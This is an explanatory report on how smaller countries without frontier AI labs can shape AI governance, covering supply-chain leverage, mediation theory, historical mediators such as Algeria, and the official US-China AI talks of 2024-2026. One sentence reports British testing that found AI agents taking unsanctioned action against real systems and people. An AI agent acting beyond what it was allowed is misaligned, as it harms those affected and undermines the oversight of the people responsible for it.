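# What smaller countries can do in AI governance without a frontier lab: brokering US-China talks, hosting meetings and attracting data centres

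## What a country without a frontier lab still controls

AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and institutions through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable models (frontier developers, or frontier labs) are almost all American or Chinese. The other 190 or so countries use those models and are affected by them, but they lack the direct power over a developer that comes from having its head office at home. They do have things that the two powers and their companies want, such as electricity and neutral places to meet. Several have tried to use these to gain influence by offering Washington and Beijing a place to talk, hosting summits, testing foreign models, supplying sites for data centres or working together.

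### From chip to released model

To build a frontier model, a developer first needs chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, using circuit-printing machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, installs tens of thousands of chips in a data centre and secures enough electricity to run and cool them. Training takes weeks or months, during which the chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer then releases the model by selling access to it over the internet or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

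AI researchers call computing power "compute" and measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that analysts use as a standard unit of compute, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach the threshold.

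Apart from chipmaking, nearly all of this happens in two countries, and mostly in one. *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated data collection from the American research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) uses the same data to report that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though some of those machines are outside the United States.

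Investment follows the same pattern, though the figures understate China's position. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) cites Stanford estimates that private investment in AI in 2025 came to almost $286 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China, but the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. The OECD puts the American share of the world's AI venture capital that year at about 75%, the EU's at 6%, and China's and Britain's at 5% each. Yet Chinese developers produced 35 notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from America and eight from South Korea, according to a South Korean ministry's count that Brookings cites. Other countries look unlikely to catch up. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out that the most ambitious projects elsewhere promise to reach the capacity that America had a year earlier.

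The US government also has a say over who can use finished AI models. Export controls are rules, here mainly American ones, on who may buy or use advanced AI chips and on what conditions. According to Brookings, the US government extended them to finished models in June 2026, when it ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

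### Who counts as an AI middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models where they are developed, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some say in how others deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. A definition based on wealth would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London think tank Chatham House, instead defines middle powers by ambition, as countries that cannot compete with the US and China but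 still aim to influence AI.

A country's position relative to the frontier can be checked. Schwab and colleagues ask whether any developer headquartered in the jurisdiction had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model using at least 10^26 operations, according to published estimates. France and Canada fall just short. Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release their own general-purpose models, but with less compute than the threshold. One larger training run could put either country over it without much changing that country's influence relative to the United States.

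Britain is a difficult case because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading labs, has its head office in London. Schwab and colleagues still include the UK among their twenty, which makes sense if a lab counts as belonging to its owner's country. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million. At the time, people saw the deal as a vote of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now regards it as a major strategic loss. British law still applies to the London offices, but the American parent company decides what to train, on which chips and when to release it.

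"Smaller" refers to the size of a country's AI industry, so India counts as a smaller country even though it has more people than China. The term "smaller country" is broader than "AI middle power" and includes states with little influence as markets or rule-makers.

### What these countries hold

Countries without a frontier lab vary widely in how much of the AI supply chain they hold. In *AI supply chain country report*, the Cambridge researchers Liu and Turobov (2026) split the chain into 137 elements, such as helium or chip design, and recorded which of them each jurisdiction's firms supply and which its territory hosts. The United States and China appear in most or all of the chain's 14 layers. Japanese firms appear across a broad range of layers, while those of many African, Gulf and Southeast Asian states are often confined to one or two. A country's firms may also supply more elements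 than its territory hosts, or fewer. Swiss firms hold nine positions in the chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. A government's options depend partly on whether its positions come from its firms or its territory, though neither kind of position amounts to control.

The number of positions probably matters less than whether the buyer can go elsewhere. ASML is the world's only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips, so a chipmaker that falls out with the Netherlands cannot buy them from another country. Japan supplies semiconductor materials, wafers and production equipment that are also hard to replace. Harvard's Belfer Center lists Kazakhstan's assets as its location, energy, minerals and careful diplomacy between major powers, but a data-centre company that dislikes the terms in Astana can find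 electricity in many other places. Kazakhstan's home industry adds little to its bargaining power. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Presented Its First Country AI Report*, venture investment in Kazakh AI projects reached $73 million in 2025. That is less than a two-thousandth of the American total. Kenya scored 3.42, against 8.15 for France, and came last of the twenty jurisdictions on the composite score that Schwab and colleagues built from indicators of economic weight, defence, resources and compute, diplomacy, institutions and participation in AI governance.

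Even the Netherlands only partly controls sales of its chip-making equipment. Brookings notes that American rules cover some equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, so Washington can restrict sales too.

Land and electricity are the assets most countries can offer, and demand for both is rising. Chatham House thinks it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030 and that it may give middle powers more leverage than any other input to AI. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuel, while cold air in Sweden, Finland and Canada cuts the cost of cooling data centres.

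Countries with big markets gain the most leverage from controlling access to them. According to Brookings, access to Europe's market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but a company that finds the rules awkward in a country of five million people can stay away. Few governments have used market access as leverage over AI developers themselves. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models.

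Votes are the most evenly spread asset. Kenya's vote in the United Nations General Assembly counts as much as America's, though the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. Influence over drafting is less evenly spread. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, and Schwab and colleagues found no African country among them.

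Expertise can win a country more attention than its size would. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published an account of nineteen events in which AI agents under test took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Developers and other governments have an obvious interest in such findings. But experts can leave, and Chatham House observes that a steady stream of them moved to the United States after the DeepMind sale.

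That leaves diplomatic standing, meaning that both the US and China will take a country's calls and send delegations to its capital. This standing costs little to maintain, but a country cannot acquire it quickly. It may be the strongest asset a state like Kazakhstan has.

### Four ways to play the hand

Chatham House recommends four approaches to countries that want more control over the AI they use.

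The first option is to specialise in one or two segments of the supply chain and try to become indispensable there, as the Netherlands did with ASML and Taiwan with TSMC. This requires heavy investment and a correct guess about what developers will need in the 2030s. It also requires a government willing to block the sale of a promising firm, the lesson Chatham House draws from the sale of DeepMind. TSMC was founded in 1987, so the approach favours countries that started long ago.

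Another option is to align with one power and commit fully to its technology in return for access, investment and security. The United Arab Emirates did this when it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and Chatham House judges that Abu Dhabi's money and energy won it good terms. A country that aligns this way gives up the rival's technology and markets, and its patron's priorities could shift. Alignment also does not guarantee supply. When Anthropic suspended its models in June 2026, users in allied countries lost access along with everyone else.

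Countries that dislike both options can pool resources with their peers by buying compute jointly, harmonising rules and bargaining as a bloc. The EU has gone furthest. Chatham House expects this to bring it some autonomy and leverage but no place at the frontier, and the gap in spending supports that view. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money meant to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. By comparison, five American companies may together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects this year, according to figures published by Brookings. Smaller groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, might find it easier to agree.

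Hedging means keeping ties with both powers, or at least with several suppliers, to avoid depending on any one of them. Chatham House thinks it suits technically strong countries such as Japan and Singapore, because it requires making American cloud services, Chinese hardware and domestic models work together, but warns that it can make every supplier suspicious. Hedging has limits even for Japan. Noetra, a Japanese venture building models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings points out leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. Kazakhstan has hedged by joining both Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, and the China-initiated World AI Cooperation Organisation.

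All four approaches are ways to secure AI for use at home. A country may succeed at any of them without changing how the US, China or the labs act.

### Go-betweens, and how to judge them

Trying to change that conduct often means acting as an intermediary between the two powers, through good offices or mediation. A third party offering good offices brings the two sides together by lending a venue, passing messages or arranging the logistics, without proposing terms. A mediator goes further and may carry information between the sides, draft terms, or add rewards and penalties of its own. Talks are called track 1 if only officials take part, track 2 if only private experts do, and track 1.5 if both do.

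Governments that host such talks usually call them a success. That can mean that a meeting took place, that the participants agreed on a text, or that a government or company changed its conduct, for example by delaying a release, running a test it would otherwise have skipped, or loosening an export rule. Each of these is harder to achieve than the one before, and only a change of conduct alters the risks to people outside the talks.

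Another question at every level is whether the same result would have come about without the smaller country's contribution. The answer has to come from circumstantial evidence, such as whether another country had offered a venue, who wrote the clause that stayed in the final text, and what the company's policy was the month before.

Suppose a small neutral republic hosts an AI summit. The United States and China send ministers, five frontier developers send executives, and everyone endorses a declaration that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. A year later, the five companies are running the same tests on the same schedule as before the summit, and none has delayed or altered a model. The summit produced a meeting and a declaration but did not change the companies' conduct. Whether the republic deserves credit for the meeting and the declaration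 depends on what would have happened without it, which an observer could not tell from the closing ceremony. If the ministers had already planned to meet at a G20 summit the following month and sign much the same words, the republic made little difference. If Beijing had rejected every other host as too close to Washington, neither the meeting nor the declaration would have happened without the republic. Suppose instead that one of the five companies did add a new test that year, because a Californian law required it. That would be a real change in conduct, but the summit would not have caused it.

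## How a third country can help two rivals reach an agreement

Two governments that would both gain from a deal can still fail to reach one. Neither wants to look weak by asking for talks, each has reason to exaggerate how long it will hold out, and each may doubt that the other would keep a promise. Political scientists study what a mediator can do about these problems, but most of their evidence comes from wars and military crises, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

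### Five services and what they require

A third country can provide a venue, carry messages, draft terms, add rewards or penalties of its own, and verify that both sides comply. These roles are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

The host must provide secure buildings, visas for both delegations and officials who can keep journalists at a distance, which most governments can do. Both sides must also be able to attend without losing face, which rules out the rivals' own capitals and usually those of their close allies.

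A third country can help by carrying messages between two governments that dare not contact each other directly. *International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985), a comparison of eight cases, calls a mediator who does this a communicator. A government can suggest a concession through a communicator without appearing weak, and can deny having offered it if the other side refuses. The third country needs access to decision-makers on both sides and has to report accurately what each side says.

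Some rivals are so committed to their positions that they cannot think of terms both could accept. A mediator who suggests terms (a "formulator") has to know the subject well enough to find a trade. In 1975 Algeria helped Iran and Iraq swap concessions on two disputes. Iraq accepted the river boundary that Iran wanted, and Iran stopped supporting Kurdish rebels in Iraq. A country that wanted to draft terms on AI would need officials who understand how developers train and test models.

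A mediator needs resources to offer rewards or impose penalties. Henry Kissinger, as US secretary of state, offered economic aid to white settlers in Rhodesia while trying to negotiate an end to their rule. Zartman and Touval call this kind of mediator a manipulator. In *Politics by Means Other than War*, a statistical study of how governments choose mediators and tactics, Beardsley (2006) expects smaller states to be unable to act as manipulators. The study found that the probability of manipulation was 29% higher when a great power mediated. Even a rich Gulf state would struggle to find a reward large enough to persuade the United States or China.

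Verification takes inspectors, technical skill and permission to enter sensitive sites, often for years. Beardsley's list of 34 mediation tactics groups verification with threats and incentives, because monitoring makes cheating less attractive. But verification depends less on wealth or military strength than those tactics do, so a smaller country with the right experts could plausibly offer it.

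Zartman and Touval identify three sources of a mediator's leverage, meaning its ability to move the parties. The parties may need a solution that they cannot find alone. The mediator may be able to shift its support towards one of them, for instance by changing its vote at the United Nations. Or it may have money and other benefits to give or withhold. In the cases they studied, leverage came mostly from the parties' need for a solution, which a mediator can make them notice but cannot create. A poor country can therefore mediate well if the rivals already want a way out, but it can do little to hurry them if they are content to keep competing.

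Mediators also stake their reputations on a deal, so they tend to want one more than the parties do, which weakens their bargaining position. Small and medium states still mediate because they have few other ways to raise their international standing. Mediating can also help a country avoid taking sides when both rivals press it to.

Rivals may accept a mediator that is closer to one side. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation with India in 1966, although the Soviet Union was closer to India, because the Soviet Union could bring India into an agreement and wanted better relations with Pakistan. Zartman (2008) argues in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* that bias helps, provided the mediator gets the side it favours to agree.

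### Helsinki, Vienna and Algiers

In November 1969 American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki to open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which alternated between Helsinki and Vienna for two and a half years. Finland and Austria, both neutral, provided security, hospitality and a setting both superpowers accepted, and they proposed no terms. The delegations often met in their own embassies.

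The talks succeeded in May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers. But the hosts, Finland and Austria, had little to do with the result. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, broke the main deadlock in private exchanges in Washington in 1971. Neither side needed an outsider to verify the deal, since each could count the other's missile silos by satellite and the treaty forbade interfering with those satellites. The two governments did need somewhere to meet, but it did not have to be Finland or Austria, and they moved the talks to Geneva when a second round began later in 1972.

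Algeria mediated talks between the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981. Iranian revolutionaries had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States had responded with sanctions and a freeze on Iranian assets. Iran's leaders would not negotiate with American officials face to face, so Algerian diplomats carried proposals between the two capitals and explained to the Iranians what an American president could legally promise.

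Algeria also helped to shape the agreement. Each government committed itself to declarations that Algeria issued, so Iran never had to sign a treaty with the United States. Washington moved almost $8 billion of Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money could be released once Algeria certified that the 52 remaining hostages had left Iran. A tribunal in The Hague would rule on the remaining financial claims. Algeria carried messages, helped to draft terms and verified the hostages' departure without paying anyone to agree.

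According to Zartman and Touval, American officials valued Algeria as a mediator for its access to people close to Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, not for its impartiality. Algeria seems to have hoped for goodwill from the American public at a time when the United States was supporting Morocco, its adversary in the war over Western Sahara.

Algeria's contribution to the release of the hostages was probably much harder to replace than Finland's. Few governments had the confidence of both Tehran and Washington, and the declarations and the escrow account solved problems that a change of venue would not have. The hostages might still have been released without Algeria, since West Germany had already hosted an early contact between the two sides and circumstances had moved in favour of a deal. The hostages had served their purpose in Iranian domestic politics, Iraq had invaded Iran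 in September 1980, and a new American president was about to take office.

### What the statistics show

Two cases are too few to show which kind of mediation works best. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Biswas, Beardsley and colleagues, 2006) compares three styles using records of international crises from 1918 to 2001. In facilitation, the mediator provides venues and carries messages. In formulation, it drafts text and makes proposals, and in manipulation it uses rewards, penalties and verification. The paper examines whether crises mediated in each style ended in a formal agreement, whether the mediator helped to end them, and whether tension fell afterwards.

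Manipulation had the strongest effect on reaching an agreement and on ending the crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension in the longer run. Druckman and Waters (2006), in *Research Digest*, report that formulation came second for agreements but did not reduce tension. They suggest that facilitation reduces tension more because outside pressure can get rivals to sign without revealing what each side can accept.

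Beardsley estimates the overall effect of mediation using a version of the same dataset, in which 131 of 436 crises had a mediator and the mediator used manipulation in 44 of the 131. A formal agreement was 32 percentage points more likely in crises with a mediator, or 36 points after adjusting for the circumstances of the crisis. In a second dataset, which divides disputes into phases, the difference was 11 points in a simple comparison and 43 in a model that also accounted for why the parties had a mediator.

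The range is wide because it is hard to separate a mediator's effect from the difficulty of the dispute. Governments often accept mediation when they already expect a deal. President Jimmy Carter got much of the credit for the peace between Egypt and Israel after the Camp David talks of 1978, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already travelled to Jerusalem the year before, at considerable political risk. Strong mediators also tend to take on the hardest disputes, which makes them look less effective than they are. In Beardsley's crisis data, a great-power mediator appeared to make almost no difference before the model accounted for this, but raised the chance of success by 55 percentage points afterwards. The correction deserves little weight because it relied on an estimated correlation of exactly −1, which Beardsley did not find believable.

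Experiments avoid part of the problem, because the researchers decide who gets a mediator. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined historical data with experiments and found that mediation was associated with more agreements in both. In the experiments, it also led to shorter crises and more satisfied participants. Manipulation again did better than facilitation. But people in a simulated crisis have no army, voters or rival ministries to worry about. Rohner, reviewing the wider literature on mediation and peace agreements, concludes that a causal effect has been difficult to establish.

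Researchers also disagree about how long the benefits last. *Sticks and carrots for peace* (Ruhe and Volg, 2021) re-examined evidence that manipulative mediation causes problems later. It found that crises with manipulative mediation were followed by more stability than crises with no mediator, though the advantage faded after several years. It found no link between lighter forms of mediation and stability. *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (Beardsley, 2021) accepted that lighter mediation does less for lasting peace than the original analysis had suggested, but maintained that nearly all the other findings still held. This matters for smaller countries because lighter mediation is most of what they can offer.

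### Why a mediator who only wants peace may be ignored

Mediators often try to win a concession by warning one side that the other will otherwise fight. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would go to war over the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but Britain did go to war. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the failure to Haig's sympathy for Britain, which gave him a reason to issue the warning whether or not it was true. Kydd argues that a neutral peacemaker has the same problem.

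A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 points. B is either unresolved, and will settle for 30, or resolved, and will fight unless A offers 60. A thinks the two are equally likely. If A offers 30, an unresolved B accepts and A keeps 70, while a resolved B fights and A ends up with 35. That averages 52.5 for A. Offering 60 avoids conflict but leaves A with 40. So A offers 30, and conflict follows half the time.

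A mediator who knew whether B was resolved would prevent conflict if A believed her. A would offer 30 to an unresolved B and 60 to a resolved B, and would then expect 55. The mediator cannot simply ask B, because an unresolved B would claim to be resolved to get a better offer. She needs her own source of information, such as research, contacts or an intelligence service.

A mediator who cared only about peace and was never wrong would tell the truth about a resolved B, because a low offer would start a conflict. She would have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth about an unresolved B, since B would accept either 30 or 60. But suppose her evidence is wrong one time in ten. If it suggests that B is unresolved and she says so, A offers 30 and runs a 10% risk of conflict. If she says "resolved" instead, A offers 60 and runs no risk. She will therefore say "resolved" whatever her evidence.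 A can work this out, so A ignores her and offers 30, and conflict follows half the time, as it would without her.

A mediator who shares A's interests, by contrast, tells the truth. When her evidence suggests that B is unresolved, A can expect 66.5 from a low offer and 40 from a high one, so falsely warning that B is resolved would reduce A's expected share by 26.5 points. A can therefore also believe her when she says that B is resolved. Although she sometimes makes mistakes, the chance of conflict falls from 50% to 5% and A's expected share rises to 53.25. She does not have to be a close ally. If she would lose 20 points in a conflict, telling the truth adds a 10% risk of that loss, an average of 2 points. She will tell the truth even if she cares only a thirteenth as much about A's share as A does.

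Kydd reaches the same conclusion when resolve varies along a continuous range. The mediator must lean at least somewhat towards the side she is advising. The main success story is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who in 1999 helped to persuade Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Serbia could believe a Russian warning of a ground invasion because Russia was on its side, though Kydd notes that at least one scholar disputes this reading. Mediators who favour one side but know the other well are rare, because the people who know a side well are often its friends. In AI talks, Washington might believe a close American ally's account of China's intentions, but the ally might not know much about them.

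Kydd acknowledges that the model covers only a mediator's warnings about the other side's resolve. A third country can also help in ways that don't require the rivals to believe what it says. It can host talks, or it can propose a draft text, which they can judge by reading it.

Repeated dealings also give a mediator a reason to be honest. In the example, a false warning removes a 10% risk of conflict today. If A finds out and ignores the mediator in the next dispute, the risk of conflict in that dispute rises from 5% to 50%. A mediator who cares equally about both disputes should tell the truth if the chance of being caught exceeds about 22%. This lie is hard to catch, because B takes the 60 and nobody learns that it would have taken 30. Over many disputes, though, A might notice that the mediator has never reported that B was unresolved. Norway and Switzerland, which mediate often, have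 more of a reputation to protect than a country hosting its first talks.

Different tasks may also call for different mediators. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) considers a mediator who tells each side whether it can trust the other to cooperate. In a single round of dealings, mediators who want only cooperation still fail, as do those biased towards one side. Mediators succeed if they care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and are not too averse to conflict. A neutral mediator, in the sense of one whose position lies between the two sides, can therefore build trust if it has a stake in the issue. A Peace Science Digest summary of research on civil wars similarly distinguishes leverage based on material strength from leverage based on information, knowledge of the conflict and visible commitment to the peace process.

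For an AI agreement, trust may matter more than resolve. Singapore fits Kydd's description fairly closely, because it uses technology from both powers and would suffer from a serious AI accident whichever of them caused it. A country that mainly wants the prestige of hosting does not fit, and neither does one that a US-China conflict would ruin, since it would have a strong reason to vouch for both sides regardless of the evidence.

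### What would make AI easier or harder to mediate

Secrecy is an obstacle to mediation. Developers keep their strongest unreleased models, training methods and many test results to themselves, and governments may classify what they learn. A mediator who wants to tell Washington something credible about Chinese capabilities, or Beijing something credible about American ones, needs independent knowledge, and a country without a frontier lab starts with less of it than either the US or China. The arms negotiators of 1969 could work around secrecy because American satellites had already counted the Soviet missiles. Soviet officials disclosed so little about their own forces that the two delegations worked largely from American figures.

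Satellites cannot do the same for AI. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate its electricity use from the cooling equipment, but they cannot see whether the chips inside are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. A finished model is also hard to track, because somebody can copy its weights onto a few drives. Chips are easier to track, because few companies make the advanced ones and the largest training runs need tens of thousands of them. A limit on large clusters would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on what a model can do.

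Weak verification both helps and hurts a smaller country's prospects. It creates a job that the superpowers did not need Finland or Austria to do, and a country with good technical staff might fill it, perhaps by certifying test results that both sides accept. But it also makes the powers less willing to sign anything, and even an inspector they both trust cannot do the job if neither grants access.

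A mediator would also have to persuade private companies. A promise by the American government means little if AI developers can ignore it, and they may have commercial reasons to resist. The Algiers settlement is a partial precedent, since American banks held much of the frozen Iranian money and had claims against Iran. The banks' lawyers negotiated over the loans, and Carter then used executive orders to carry out the settlement. The American government can also give orders to AI developers, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. A mediator would still need to know which commitments a government can enforce and which depend on a company's consent.

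The largest difficulty may be that neither power feels much need for help. Mediation tends to start when both sides see that they cannot win without unacceptable losses, and a government that expects to win the AI race, or to catch up, does not yet see this. It might even join talks in order to stall, and Beardsley finds that mediation works best when the parties have no incentive to do so. A serious accident could quickly make the two powers more willing to accept help.

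Until then, narrow subjects look more promising than broad ones. Zartman and Touval observe that the Red Cross can work with very little leverage because governments regard the treatment of prisoners as secondary to their vital interests. An arrangement for the two powers to warn each other about runaway AI systems would require them to give up little and accept few inspections, whereas a cap on the size of training runs would affect what both see as the source of their future strength.

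## Third countries in the official US-China talks on AI

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments discussed AI at six official meetings. Switzerland and Peru hosted the first two, and the other four took place in the United States or China.

| Meeting | Why it took place there | Result on AI | Third country's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Neutral ground | Exchange of views | Switzerland was the location |
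| Lima, November 2024 | Peru chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) | Understanding on human control of nuclear weapons | Peru hosted the wider summit |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump visited Xi | Agreement to start a government dialogue | None on record |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Trade officials were preparing Xi's visit to Washington | American proposal for incident notifications | None on record |
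| Washington, September 2026 | Xi returned Trump's visit | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | None on record |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | China chaired APEC | Understanding on humans in military decisions | None on record |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. After months of preparation, the delegations met in Geneva the following May. They issued no joint statement and announced no projects. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese used much the same words, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology and geopolitics newsletter Geopolitechs.

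The two teams came to discuss different things. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other delegation, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese mainly wanted the United States to lift its export controls. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese side also suggested joint research projects and wanted the United Nations to have more influence over AI rules.

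Switzerland appears in these accounts only as the place where the delegations met. The problem was the agenda, which a better venue would not have fixed. A go-between with access to both governments might have asked each what it planned to discuss, noticed the mismatch and suggested that they send different people. Nothing in the accounts suggests that either side asked Switzerland to do this.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the APEC summit in Lima that November. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs considers this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not make such decisions by itself. But the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not any software that might give a president warnings or recommend targets. Neither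 government had added any details by May 2026, according to *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026).

Peru hosted Biden and Xi because it was Peru's turn to chair APEC. Another chair would probably have brought them together just as well.

### Beijing, New York and Washington

Official talks on AI then lapsed for about eighteen months. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about reviving them and more concerned with chip controls. Interest returned in the spring of 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that found security flaws human experts had missed for decades. China had no early access to it, and Laurie Chen of Reuters reported Chinese concerns that criminals could use it to break into the country's software and financial systems.

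Chen reported that before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials had suggested a formal dialogue led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The White House had not formally announced it by then, but Bessent had already said on television that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors". Trump was less definite, saying in another interview that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor.

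The Beijing visit led to the choice of Washington for the next summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that Trump would welcome Xi there in the autumn. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would hold AI talks before Xi arrived.

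Those talks took place inside a trade negotiation, so the officials who had been bargaining over tariffs and rare earths became responsible for AI too. On 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and his team for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the eighth round of US-China economic and trade consultations and the first to include a dialogue on AI, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

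Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to the Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not cover chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. The proposal therefore avoided the subject that had divided the delegations in Geneva.

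China agreed within the week. Late on 25 September, the White House published the results of the Washington summit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting by November. China's foreign ministry issued its own one-page statement. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

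Berkowitz notes that neither side has explained which incidents would be reported through the channel or what a notification would contain. The theft of a model would presumably count, but a developer's near miss might not. Two months after Bessent's proposal, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

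### Shenzhen, and Miami in December

By October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of them.

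Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions. The first wording could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack.

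The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" but mentions no military agreement. If both leaders meant what Bessent described, they went well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Without a shared text, it is hard to tell what either military would have to change.

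The American and Chinese presidents may have made more progress with each other than a larger group of countries had. By mid-2024, more than 50 governments supported an American-written declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China had declined to sign it. China may have objected more to the United States having written the declaration than to its contents.

Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of the new AI dialogue, which the two governments had planned for November. Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in China that week. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) lists energy and nuclear risks as the subjects of their agreements. Russia took part as a nuclear power with its own interests, not as a go-between.

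Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort in Miami. Their main unresolved issues are tariffs and a trade truce that they extended by only two months in September. Many other governments will attend the summit, but the United States is the host.

### Why the trade talks kept moving

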